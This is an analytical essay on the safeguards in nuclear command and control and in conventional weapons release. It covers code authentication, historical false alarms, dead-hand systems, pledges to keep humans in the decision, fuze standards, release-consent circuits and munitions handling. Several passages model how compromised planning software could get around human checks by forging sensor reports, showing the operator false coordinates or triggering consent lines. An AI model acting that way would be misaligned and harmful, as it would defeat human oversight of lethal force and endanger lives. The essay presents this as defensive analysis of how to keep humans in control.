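A match between the message and the sealed codes proves that the sender had access to the right codes. Few people do, so the crew can infer that the order came from a proper command centre. The match does not show what the president knew or the president's state of mind.

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. His question was fair, but a force whose crews each judged the president's reasons could not be relied on to carry out a lawful order. The people at the top therefore decide whether to attack, and crews judge only whether the message is authentic.

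The system also depends on keeping the codes safe. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Clinton, wrote in a memoir that the White House once lost the president's code card for months while aides assured the Pentagon that the president had it. The loss threatened the "always" half of the rule more than the "never" half, because without the card the president might have struggled to prove an order was real.

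Blair (2014) reports in *MAD Fiction* that a secret Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found a weakness that could have let hackers take over the main radio site that sends launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected order. Blair does not explain how a hacker would have got valid codes, which control of the transmitter would not supply, but the Navy evidently did not want to rely on codes alone. Air Force Minuteman crews did not get the same change, because a delay during a surprise attack could mean losing their missiles.

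Strategic Command measures how reliably crews act on a valid order, but its planning formulas take the validity of the order for granted. Hayes sets out how it estimates the probability that a weapon arrives at its target:

probability of arrival = chance of surviving until launch × weapon reliability × chance of getting past defences × (1 − chance of hitting terrain on the way)

With invented values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the formula gives about 80 percent. It has no term for whether the crew receives the order and carries it out in time. If crews did so nine times in ten, the true figure would be about 72 percent. Strategic Command collects data on crews' performance, but it uses them to spot trends and keeps them out of this calculation. Hayes worries that the resulting overconfidence could make a president more willing to use the weapons. The formula also has no term for an order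 that should never have gone out, and it's hard to see how anyone could estimate the chance of that.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The War on the Rocks article on training for surprise attack traced the two alarms to a training tape and a 46-cent chip. On 9 November 1979, data simulating a large Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system, and screens at several command posts showed incoming missiles. Officers held an emergency conference, interceptors took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board. Meanwhile, NORAD staff contacted the satellite and radar stations directly. None had detected a launch, and the alarm ended after about six minutes.

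On 3 June 1980 the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, different command posts saw different ones, and NORAD's sensors had detected nothing. The false numbers came from test messages that NORAD constantly sent to check its lines to the other headquarters. These messages had the format of real attack warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty chip had started to replace some of the zeros with twos. The same fault caused another false warning three days later.

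Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote in a memoir that one of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call in the night reporting roughly 220 missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. He was about to telephone Carter when a third call came to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Historians have had trouble matching the story to a date.

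Everyone in these chains held real authority and used it properly. If Carter had ordered a launch, the codes would have matched and the crews would have had no grounds to refuse. In both cases the remedy was to ask a source that the faulty system did not control, which would also help the bank clerks with their forged payment instruction. This worked because the errors arose after the sensors, in the computers and lines that passed on their data.

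The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to catch because the satellites themselves were wrong, registering sunlight on high clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and partly because ground radars had not confirmed them. He later admitted he had been far from certain.

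A compromised planner would make fewer obvious mistakes than a broken chip. It would have no reason to show 200 missiles on one screen and none on another, or to report only five. If it could also forge reports from the radar and satellite stations, phone calls like those that ended the American alarms would help only if the person who answered checked the sensor's own output.

### A decision in minutes

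An example with invented figures shows the value of those calls. Suppose a real surprise attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and one serious false alarm happens every year. An alarm by itself is then real about 1 time in 1,000. If a second type of sensor always confirms a real attack and wrongly confirms a false alarm 1 time in 100, an alarm it confirms is real about 1 time in 11. If a call to the stations is equally good at catching errors, an alarm that the call also confirms is real about 10 times in 11.

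Anyone who skips the call because time has run out is acting on a warning that is probably false. So is anyone who calls a person reading the same processed data, because that person's agreement adds no new evidence.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Roughly, radar confirmation might take ten minutes, assessment and the conference call five, and sending the order and getting American missiles clear of their silos another five, which would leave the president ten minutes to decide. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast could leave no time. Blair cites President Reagan's memoirs for a flight time of six minutes from such a submarine to Washington.

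These limits matter only if the president wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land, a policy known as launch on warning. The strongest argument for taking more time is that the president could wait for the explosions, which no software can fake, and retaliate with the submarines that survived at sea. Blair answers that during the Cold War the weak point was the command system rather than the missiles. Declassified studies found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending orders, so a president who waited might have been unable to retaliate.

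Military planning heavily favored speed. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces as the Cold War ended, said that planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. President Obama's 2013 guidance to the armed forces kept the option of launching before impact. A year later Blair estimated that hundreds of land-based missiles could still launch within two minutes of an order, and hundreds more on submarines within twelve.

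### Delegation and the dead hand

Governments that feared losing their leaders in the first minutes of an attack sometimes gave others advance authority to order nuclear use. President Eisenhower gave certain senior commanders written authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. President Kennedy's advisers feared this would lead to an unauthorised launch. According to Blair, Kennedy did not renew Eisenhower's letters, but he did not revoke them either because he was reluctant to overrule a revered general. General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with Kennedy.

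Britain still uses a version of this. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the British government. The prime minister writes it without knowing anything about the war in which it would be used, but a false warning cannot influence its contents. The danger is that a commander could wrongly conclude that the government has been destroyed, because that judgement depends on what the submarine can receive by radio.

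The Soviet leadership disliked delegating to generals and built a system called Perimeter, or the "dead hand", that could launch small rockets over Soviet territory to broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. Accounts differ on how automatic it was. Blair writes that it "automated retaliation". A 1993 New York Times report, quoted in The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*, describes officials switching the system on in a crisis. It would then send the signal if ground sensors detected a nuclear attack on Moscow and communications with top commanders had failed.

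The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the subject in 2009, gave a different account. A Soviet leader unsure whether missiles were coming could switch the system on, so that three duty officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch the rockets if the leadership died. Hoffman's account is more recent and more detailed, and The War Zone notes that earlier stories had already pointed to a semi-automatic system. What Russia operates now is not publicly known.

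Perimeter may have made leaders less likely to launch on an unconfirmed warning, because they could hand over the decision instead. Its ground sensors respond to physical effects, such as the shock of an explosion, much as a warhead's flight sensor responds to acceleration, so a planning layer that can only write false reports could not trigger them. But if the sensors failed, or if an attacker controlled their wiring, the last check would be three people in a bunker, who would have no superior left to ask.

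The United States also had rockets that broadcast launch orders, until 1991, but they relayed an order that a command post had already issued. Its land-based missiles still switch automatically to accepting radio commands from an aircraft if the ground crews stop responding, which outsiders sometimes mistake for a dead hand. According to The War Zone, the crews prevent the switch by sending a "stand-down" command every six hours, and it happens if they leave the prompt unanswered for ten minutes. The missiles need a valid code from outside before they can launch. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot, added that other crews can answer the prompt and that no such aircraft is routinely in the air waiting to reply.

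### Promises to keep a human in the decision

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, but the promises cover different parts of the chain.

| Commitment | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Policy of the Biden administration, which does not bind its successors |
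| Joint paper by Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Political pledge |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement with no means of verification |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025, signed in December 2024 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of command messages and positive human action in executing the president's decisions | Law, but only as a statement of policy |
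| Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 | No AI or autonomy for any decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon | Draft |

The 2022 texts are the broadest because they include "informing" a decision, which on a natural reading covers warning and advice. Their wording still allows the human in the loop to be someone who reads a summary written by software and passes it on. An American declaration on military AI, which other countries later joined, used almost the same wording in February 2023, but the version published that November omitted the sentence on nuclear weapons.

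Britain promised in 2022 to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. That wording still allows extensive use of AI below the political level.

President Biden and President Xi made their statement in Lima, six months after an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western pledge, so it was a change for China. The statement covers only the decision itself. A country could let software detect the attack, rank the responses and draft the order, and still comply if a person approved the result. Russia does not appear to have published an equivalent pledge.

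In the United States, the dispute has moved to Congress. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill on 10 June. The draft bans AI from the decision to launch nuclear weapons but not from targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to cover in a separate bill. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described the draft as essentially banning the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, but software could still transmit the order or persuade the person who gives it.

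Most of the committee's language follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days earlier. The bill would require Pentagon officials to review AI systems before development and again before fielding, and each approval would last three years. It is unclear whether a missile-warning program would face this review, because one clause applies it to AI capabilities in general and another exempts autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

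The committee's draft would also create a record of system failures and near misses, which would help with false warnings. But the office that would oversee testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to Liang. The House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own rules.

None of this appears to have become law. A Senate vote to begin considering the bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only got through committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

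The administration has loosened other limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. On 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. If suppliers cannot restrict how the military uses their models, only the law and the Pentagon's own policy limit that use, and American law does not ban AI outright from nuclear warning or advice.

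### The case for AI in nuclear warning, and the case against

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI would improve commanders' decisions but must never make those decisions for them. Much of the case for AI is that software that sorts sensor data in seconds could give the president more time to think and staff more time to telephone the radar stations. Software could also catch faults. A program that compared the screens at each headquarters with the raw sensor reports would have flagged the 1980 alarm almost at once. Software could also route messages around damaged communications links and look for intruders.

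In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two retired officers, argued that new missiles were cutting the time to respond so much that the United States might need its own dead hand, an AI system with responses chosen in advance. General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, strongly supported military AI but said nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated.

Shanahan had good reason to pause. No country has fired a salvo of nuclear missiles at another, so a program that recognises such attacks would have to learn mostly from simulations. The false data of 1979 were a simulation, and a model trained on similar material might have been especially likely to mistake them for a real attack. Users could also learn little from its accuracy over thousands of quiet days about how it would behave in a crisis.

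Speed might not leave more time for thought either, since commanders could use the minutes saved to shorten the schedule. People also tend to trust software's advice too readily. Merging satellite and radar data into one assessment can destroy the independence that makes the second sensor useful. In the invented figures above, an alarm that two separate sensors support is about 90 times as likely to be real as an alarm from one. If a single faulty program reports for both, the second sensor adds nothing.

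It would also be hard to know how well such a system worked. General John Hyten, who headed Strategic Command in 2019, told Congress that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months. He said he could not really explain why, because the network was built fifty years earlier in many different ways. Hayes points out that the testing instruction has no measures for the reliability of AI or for performance under cyberattack, and that any newer methods are not public.

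Warning software is safest when people can still check with the radar crew directly. Software that searches for faults in a display, for example, can be wrong without cutting off that contact. A program that combines every sensor into a single assessment is more dangerous, particularly if it also proposes the response, because the president's advisers would then get both the assessment of an attack and the recommended response from one system. Keeping staff at the radar and satellite stations who can read the raw signals, and a telephone line to them that bypasses that system, would cost very little by comparison.

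## Release switches and fuzes in conventional weapons

Conventional bombs and missiles rely on metal pins, a few switches, a release button pressed by the pilot and a fuze to prevent an unintended explosion. They have no coded locks and need no launch votes. Designers added the pins, switches and other safeguards mainly to protect people near the weapon from accidents. They do that well, but they offer much less protection against an attack on the wrong place.

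### A guided bomb from take-off to release

After a loading crew hangs a guided bomb under a fighter, safety pins with red streamers keep the rack from opening. Ground staff pull the pins shortly before take-off, and after that the aircraft's circuits have to prevent an accidental release. A switch on the landing gear normally keeps the release circuit unpowered while the aircraft's weight rests on its wheels.

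The pilot keeps the master arm switch, which connects power to the release circuits, on "safe" until the attack. The pilot then presses a button on the control stick to give release consent, the signal by which an operator permits a weapon to leave its launcher. With a guided bomb, the pilot usually holds the button down until the aircraft's computer calculates that the bomb can reach its target. The bomb drops only if the button and the computer both complete their parts of the circuit.

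The aircraft and the bomb exchange data through a connector that follows the military standard MIL-STD-1760. The Department of Defense (2003) describes it as a common interface for operating the weapons an aircraft carries, which earlier needed many kinds of costly special wiring. Target coordinates, fuze settings and most commands travel through the connector on a shared data line, but release consent has its own wire. A weapon should obey a dangerous command from the data line, such as one to fire its motor, only while the aircraft holds about 28 volts on the consent wire, so that garbled data alone cannot launch a missile.

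To drop a bomb, the aircraft sends current to the rack, where small explosive cartridges or compressed gas open the hooks and drive pistons that push the bomb clear. The rack has its own interlock, and overriding it must not release the bomb. The override must draw power from a separately controlled supply.

An arming wire runs from the rack to the bomb's fuze, or to the small generator that powers it. As the bomb drops, the wire stays behind and pulls free, and the fuze can begin to arm. If the pilot jettisons the bomb in an emergency, the rack releases the wire too, so the bomb falls with its fuze still safe. SAE's *AS5716A Standard Electrical and Logical Interface for Airborne Fuzing Systems* (2012) sets out an electrical counterpart, in which the fuze monitors intentional release through the weapon's connector.

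People can bypass these barriers. On 29 July 1967, a Zuni rocket fired by itself from a parked fighter on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal and started a fire that killed 134 people. Navy investigators blamed a stray electrical surge, a safety pin that failed, and crews who plugged in the rocket's firing cable too early to save time.

### Two conditions and a delay

Most fuzes up to the First World War relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to explode by accident. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a briefing from the US Army's fuze division, traces the modern rule to the Second World War, when fuzes began to need two independent conditions before they armed. The current American standard is MIL-STD-1316F, from August 2017. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) reports that work on the next edition has started and lists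 drones, hypersonic weapons, AI and new kinds of logic chip among the pressures for change.

The standard requires at least two independent safety features, each of which can keep the fuze from arming. Different conditions must release them, and at least one condition must come from launch or flight. A bomb's fuze might arm only after the arming wire pulls free and enough airflow then spins its generator. A bomb that rolls off a trailer normally meets neither condition. A nuclear warhead's flight sensor works on the same principle, but a conventional fuze has no counterpart to the strong link that closes on a signal of human intent.

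The fuze must also delay arming until the weapon is too far away for its explosion to endanger the aircraft. A longer delay protects the crew better, because a bomb falls about 175 metres below a level-flying aircraft in six seconds and about 490 metres in ten, ignoring air resistance. But a bomb dropped from 100 metres hits the ground in about 4.5 seconds, so it would not explode if the delay were six seconds. Bombs for low-level attack therefore often carry parachutes or fins that slow them down.

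Many fuzes use a metal barrier to keep a small, sensitive explosive from setting off the main charge. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) quotes the standard's strict definition of "armed" for these fuzes, under which a fuze is armed once an explosion would get past the barrier at least 0.5 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence. To show with that confidence that the barrier still works, testers would need about 600 consecutive firings in which nothing got through.

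According to Redington, the standard allows no more than one fuze in a million to arm before launch, one in 10,000 before it leaves a launch tube, and one in 1,000 before it reaches a safe distance. The limits loosen because the safety features have to release in turn for the weapon to work. If a country stored 100,000 fuzes that just met the strictest limit, the chance that at least one would arm before launch would be about one in ten.

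### What software may do inside a fuze

Older fuzes used springs, weights and clockwork. Many newer ones use programmable chips to time the delay and recognise the launch, and the 2017 edition of MIL-STD-1316 added a section on such logic. The previous edition, *MIL-STD-1316E*, already required a fuze's stored logic to remain intact in any environment the fuze could survive. *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* (Hughes, 2011) describes further rules that exclude reprogrammable chips and memory that loses its contents without power. Hughes also warned that a designer can use any logic device unsafely, including types that seem well suited.

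The rules are tightest for fuzes without a moving barrier. These use explosives that only a strong electrical pulse can set off, so safety depends on keeping electrical energy away from the firing circuit. At least three switches must block the energy, under the control of at least two safety features and at least two separate logic chips. One of the switches must pass energy only while it switches on and off continuously, so that if it sticks in either position, no energy reaches the firing circuit. The 2017 edition added a definition of common-cause failure, which could defeat both chips at once.

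The DoD Fuze Engineering Standardization Working Group, which writes many of these rules, wants a weapon's safety features in one place wherever feasible. When operational needs rule that out, designers may use a low-voltage command for part of the arming if the services' safety authorities agree. This caution is justified because software can send a command much more easily than it can imitate a fall through the air.

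These restrictions help against a compromised planner, which cannot rewrite a chip that accepts no new program or set off a bomb still hanging on its rack. But the planner could supply the fuze settings. Crews can program some modern fuzes from the cockpit, and even if the fuze works correctly, a wrong delay could make a bomb explode in the wrong place or fail to explode.

### A working bomb on the wrong target

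On 5 December 2001 an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound guided bomb on American and Afghan troops north of Kandahar, killing three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. The Washington Post later reported that a controller on the ground had changed the battery in a GPS receiver, which then displayed its own position instead of the target's. The controller passed those coordinates to the bomber.

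Every barrier described so far worked that day. The crew had permission to attack and meant to release the bomb, which flew to the coordinates it had received. The fuze armed after release and exploded the bomb on arrival. A fuze measures airflow, acceleration, time and impact, which are the same whether the bomb is falling on a lawful target or a friendly position. If a battery change could send a bomb to a friendly position by accident, a compromised planner could do so deliberately by supplying false coordinates, without touching a switch.

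### A missile's second trigger

An air-to-air missile's warhead and rocket motor could each go off at the wrong time. A motor that fires before takeoff can kill people nearby even if the warhead never arms, as happened aboard the USS Forrestal. The Pentagon therefore has a separate standard for the devices that arm and fire motors, *Munition Rocket and Missile Motor Ignition System Design, Safety Criteria for* (NPFC, 2002).

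A missile's fuze can also get a clearer sign of launch than a bomb's, because a rocket motor's hard, sustained push is difficult to reproduce on the ground, provided that the fuze measures it directly. One of Lalbahadur's quiz questions describes a fuze that relies on the missile's guidance computer to report that the missile has accelerated at 10 g for eight seconds. Lalbahadur treats this design as invalid, partly because the fuze does not sense the launch itself. That objection would matter most if an intruder controlled the guidance computer and could make it report an acceleration that never happened.

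### Grading software by how much it controls

Software does far more outside the fuze, where it times the release, manages the weapons and relays target data. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) tells engineers not to rely on failure probabilities for such software, because past data cannot predict how often a given function will fail. Instead, they combine how much harm a fault could do with how much control the software has. The table shows the results for faults that could kill someone.

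| Category | What the software controls | Work required if a fault could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Dangerous hardware, with time for independent safety mechanisms to step in | The same as category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Commands that something else must complete, with several independent protections | The same, without the analysis of code |
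| 4. Influential | Information that operators use, where avoiding an accident needs no action from them | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Nothing that affects safety | None |

The standard ranks remedies for a hazard but does not prescribe a particular switch. The preferred remedy is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a design that reduces it, engineered devices such as interlocks, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Where a fault could kill, engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone, which in practice pushes them toward independent hardware. But a team can skip the required work if the programme manager documents the high risk and the official with authority over risks of that level formally accepts it.

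The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) says that a programme will probably miss the safety requirements if its contract does not define the developer's safety tasks. NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016), which MIL-STD-882E recommends for software analysis, covers interlocks during maintenance and how an operator starts a hazardous function. The current edition of MIL-STD-882E is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which made the first changes to the 2012 text.

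The categories don't fit planning software well. A program that proposes targets doesn't command hardware, so it would probably fall into category 3 or 4. Category 3 assumes that people have several independent sources for the information they act on. If the same planning software supplies the map, the coordinates and the assessment of who is at the target, that assumption is false, and the software has more control than its category suggests.

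### One release function, wired three ways

If a computer calculates when a bomb can reach its target and then switches current to the rack itself, and nobody can intervene in time, its software is category 1 and a wrong release could kill. According to Redington, the Army's fuze reviewers assume that software and microprocessor logic have a failure probability of roughly 100 percent, so they don't have to analyse every path through the program. On that assumption, the chance of an unwanted release is 1, and the design fails.

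Now suppose the engineers wire the pilot's button into the same circuit, so that no current can reach the rack unless the pilot presses it. If a wiring fault closes that line on one flight in a million (an invented figure), the chance of an unwanted release is 1 × 0.000001, or one in a million. The hardware provides all the protection, so the reviewers can ignore the software. Redington calls this pruning the fault tree and gives a software-controlled trigger as a perfect example. The software might now qualify for category 3, but only if other independent protections back up the button. With the button alone, it would more likely stay in category 2, which requires as much work as category 1.

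The release button protects against faulty or compromised software only while the pilot is not pressing it. If the pilot holds it for ten seconds of a three-hour flight, a random software fault has about a 1 in 1,080 chance of occurring during those seconds. A compromised program could wait until the pilot presses the button. It could also show the pilot one set of coordinates and send the bomb another.

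In the last version, the engineers connect the button to the computer, which puts the voltage on the consent line after it registers a press. This saves wiring, and the weapon still receives 28 volts. But the software can now produce the voltage without a press, so the reviewers' figure returns to 1. A consent line guards against software only if software cannot switch it on, and reviewers cannot confirm this just by seeing the line on a drawing.

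### When consent arrives as a message

An operator on the ground or in another aircraft releases an uncrewed aircraft's weapons by pressing a control, and a computer turns the press into a message. A data link carries the message to the uncrewed aircraft, where another computer decodes it and the consent line closes. American crews have fired missiles from Predator and Reaper drones over such links since 2001. Newer uncrewed combat aircraft fly themselves for more of the mission, and their operators may have other aircraft and duties to manage.

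In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing builds, destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. According to Boeing, a crewed fighter found and tracked the target and shared the data with the other aircraft. An operator aboard an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft, oversaw the Ghost Bat and authorised the shot. A person therefore consented to the release, but both the consent and the data it was based on travelled over data links. A few days earlier, Turkey's uncrewed Kızılelma had hit a jet-powered target with a radar-guided missile, using its own radar to track the target. The US Air Force first flew two uncrewed fighter prototypes, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, in August and October 2025, and planned weapons tests for 2026.

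The protection in such an aircraft depends on what closes the consent line when the message arrives. If the flight computer also closes the line, the design matches the last of the three release circuits, however well the radio link is encrypted. Encryption stops an outsider from forging the message, but it doesn't protect against a compromised program on the aircraft, or one in the ground station that sends consent when nobody has pressed anything.

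A separate receiver could restore much of what the pilot's wire provided. Missiles on test flights usually carry one, with its own power supply, so that a safety officer can destroy a stray missile even if its guidance computer has failed. A consent receiver could work similarly, with its own connection to the weapon's consent line and a secret key that the flight computer does not have. The operator would need a matching device that creates a valid message only when a person physically presses it. This would answer two of the questions from the bank-vault example well, since the planner would not have the key and could not press the device.

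The operator's judgement would still depend on what the screen shows. The device could limit that weakness by tying each consent to one weapon and one set of coordinates, so that software could not use the consent for a different target. That works only if the operator gets the coordinates from a source outside the planning layer.

MIL-STD-882E says that engineers should reassess the control category of existing software when they make it part of a larger group of connected systems. Older release software needs this reassessment when it joins a network of this kind, because a program that was harmless when a pilot had to press the release button may have full control of the weapon once a message replaces the button press. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons also calls for cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the harm that an intruder could cause, but President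 Trump has ordered a rewrite of that policy.

Radio commands can now reach the fuze as well. Ostar-Exel and Picinic describe new American guidelines for remotely controlled fuzes on armed drones, and a matching NATO standard that was due for ratification in September 2026. The guidelines aim for safe, recoverable fuzes, so that a drone that has not attacked can return without endangering the people who collect it. But a radio command to arm also gives software a possible route to the fuze that an arming wire does not, so the fuze's safety depends more heavily on the conditions it still senses for itself. In July 2025 the defense secretary also told weapons boards to answer requests to arm small drones within 30 days, which leaves reviewers less time.

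If an aircraft can release a weapon only while it is receiving fresh consent, an enemy can stop a lawful strike by jamming the radio. Commanders could instead give consent for a set period or area before the aircraft flies out of contact. Consent that expires after 30 seconds would give a compromised program little time to misuse it, but could lapse before the aircraft gets into position. Consent that lasts an hour would remain valid despite jamming, but would also let the software release the weapon at any point in that hour.

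## Storage, handling and loading of munitions by people

A fighter or bomber can drop only weapons that people have loaded. Software may propose the target and, in some uncrewed aircraft, relay the release consent, but a crew still has to build each bomb, tow it to the aircraft and lift it onto a rack. Compromised planning software can't do this work itself. The protection is limited, though, because people load many weapons long before any order arrives, and those who load the rest rarely know what the weapons will hit.

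### From the depot to the runway

Depots usually ship bomb bodies, fuzes and guidance kits separately, and munitions crews at the air base assemble them. The 455th Air Expeditionary Wing's *Building bombs is a blast* (2013) describes how airmen filled orders at Bagram, in Afghanistan. When the flight line asked for munitions, the assembly shop looked up the parts in a program called the Combat Ammunition System and sent a request to the storage area. Storage staff brought the parts to a conveyor, where each airman had one job, such as attaching fins, screwing in fuzes or fitting arming wires. After an inspection, a delivery team checked the load again and drove it to the aircraft.

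Bombs are quick to assemble, but preparing the components takes longer. The munitions unit at Al Udeid, in Qatar, was finishing a bomb about every seven minutes in early 2016, according to Air Force Times' *Building bombs to drop on ISIS* (2016). In *Building bombs, saving lives*, Jones describes eight or nine people spending several hours on a large batch, mostly inspecting components before joining any of them.

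A load crew takes over at the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Armament Systems Management* (2025) sets the crew at three people for fighters and the MQ-9 drone, and four for bombers. One is in charge, another prepares the aircraft, and the lift-truck driver raises the weapon into place. Each member qualifies for one position and for particular weapons. A memorandum of January 2025 requires full-time crews to practise with each of those weapons every 90 days, instead of every six months. Loading an F-16 takes 45 to 90 minutes, including tests of the aircraft's circuits, according to Haynes in *Bombs on target*.

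Ground staff then pull the safety pins. If the aircraft comes back with weapons aboard, a crew at the end of the runway makes them safe again. The U.S. Air Force's *36WGI91-102* (2025), which sets the rules for its wing on Guam, requires the person guiding the aircraft to confirm with hand signals that the armament switches are off. The aircrew must keep their hands in view while anyone works on the weapons.

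### Arming 100 sorties

According to the U.S. Air Force's *AFCOMAC reaches a milestone*, students at its munitions school in California had built more than 275,000 munitions for 38,500 simulated sorties, or about seven per sortie. At that rate, crews would have to build roughly 700 munitions for 100 sorties.

In the school's final exercise, 70 students build about 1,000 bombs in three and a half days, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFCOMAC is the stepping stone in munitions community*. At that rate of about four bombs per student per day, building 700 bombs for 100 sorties would take about 170 person-days. If every aircraft were an F-16, three people working 45 to 90 minutes on each would add 225 to 450 hours of work, or 19 to 38 person-days of twelve hours. About 200 people could therefore arm 100 sorties in one day.

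The real number is probably higher, because the students have no other duties. Hodgman's *Munitions Airmen build bombs at record pace* reports that nearly 60 airmen at Al Udeid usually built 24 guided bombs a day and once built 66. Even at the higher rate, 700 bombs would take about 640 days of one person's work. That figure may be too high, because the unit also looked after a stockpile worth $2 billion, and seven munitions is a generous load for a fighter, which often returns with its air-to-air missiles unused. Neither estimate includes drivers, guards or controllers.

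In recent exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched a staff of more than 2,000, so even the lower estimate of handlers gives ten for every planner. Software has cut planning staff far more than it has cut ground crews.

However, crews can do much of the handling before the order. Jones describes crews keeping finished bombs in a staging area and taking them apart for inspection every six months. When an order arrives, only delivery, loading and the pins may remain, and ten load crews could arm 100 fighters in 7.5 to 15 hours. The 2026 campaign against Iran followed a long build-up in the region, so handlers must have prepared most of the first day's weapons before the order to attack.

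### Weapons already loaded and waiting

Some weapons need no handling at all once an order comes.

| Weapon | When people load it | Handling left after an order |
|---|---|---|
| Guided bomb on a fighter | Usually before each mission | Delivery, loading and pulling the pins |
| American nuclear bomb in Europe | After an order to prepare or use it | Opening the vault, handing over the bomb and loading it |
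| Minuteman missile in a silo | Months or years earlier | None |
| Trident missile on a submarine | In port, before a patrol | None |
| Cruise missile on a destroyer | Normally in port | None until the launch cells are empty |
| Patriot interceptor | When the battery prepares for duty | None until the launchers are empty |

The people who loaded a waiting missile cannot refuse a later order to fire it, so protection then comes from codes, launch votes or a crew at a console. A photograph in Dayton Daily News' *How WPAFB extends U.S. air power's reach in 'Epic Fury'* (2026) shows the destroyer USS Spruance firing a Tomahawk cruise missile on 28 February 2026, at the start of the Iran campaign. Destroyers of its type have 96 launch cells, so a crew that accepted a series of false orders could fire dozens of missiles before anyone had to load another.

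People are needed again once a destroyer's launch cells are empty, because the ship normally has to return to port to refill them. This limits how long an attack could last, whether mistaken or lawful. In October 2024 the US Navy tested equipment for reloading a cruiser at sea, which would help in a long war but also shorten the pause.

### Six warheads at Minot

Nuclear weapons have far stricter handling rules than conventional bombs, but in August 2007 the Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads across the United States. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were sending cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana as part of a programme to retire them. The B-52 carried twelve missiles, six on a pylon under each wing, and all of them should have had dummy payloads.

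Supervisors had swapped one pylon for another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. According to Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads*, schedulers updated the detailed job list but not the slides that the workshops used every day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* reports the reverse, that the swap was on the slides but not on the official schedule, though Raaberg's chronology is more detailed. By the next week the old pylon, still carrying its warheads, was back on the schedule that the wing commander approved.

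On 29 August the handling team opened the shelter holding that pylon at 8:49 a.m. and towed the pylon out at 9:12. A check of everything in a shelter should take about 45 minutes and come before any other work, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). Crews were in the habit of hitching up the trailer during the check.

| Who | What the rules required | What happened |
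|---|---|---|
| Handling team | Shine a flashlight into a small window on every missile and read the payload label | Did not check the pylon properly |
| Tow drivers | Confirm the payload before hitching the trailer | Neither did |
| Munitions controller | Confirm the weapons' status before permitting the move | Did not consult the tracking software, which correctly listed the warheads |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payloads before accepting them | Did not |
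| Load crew | Check that each missile was set to safe, but not what it contained | Did so |
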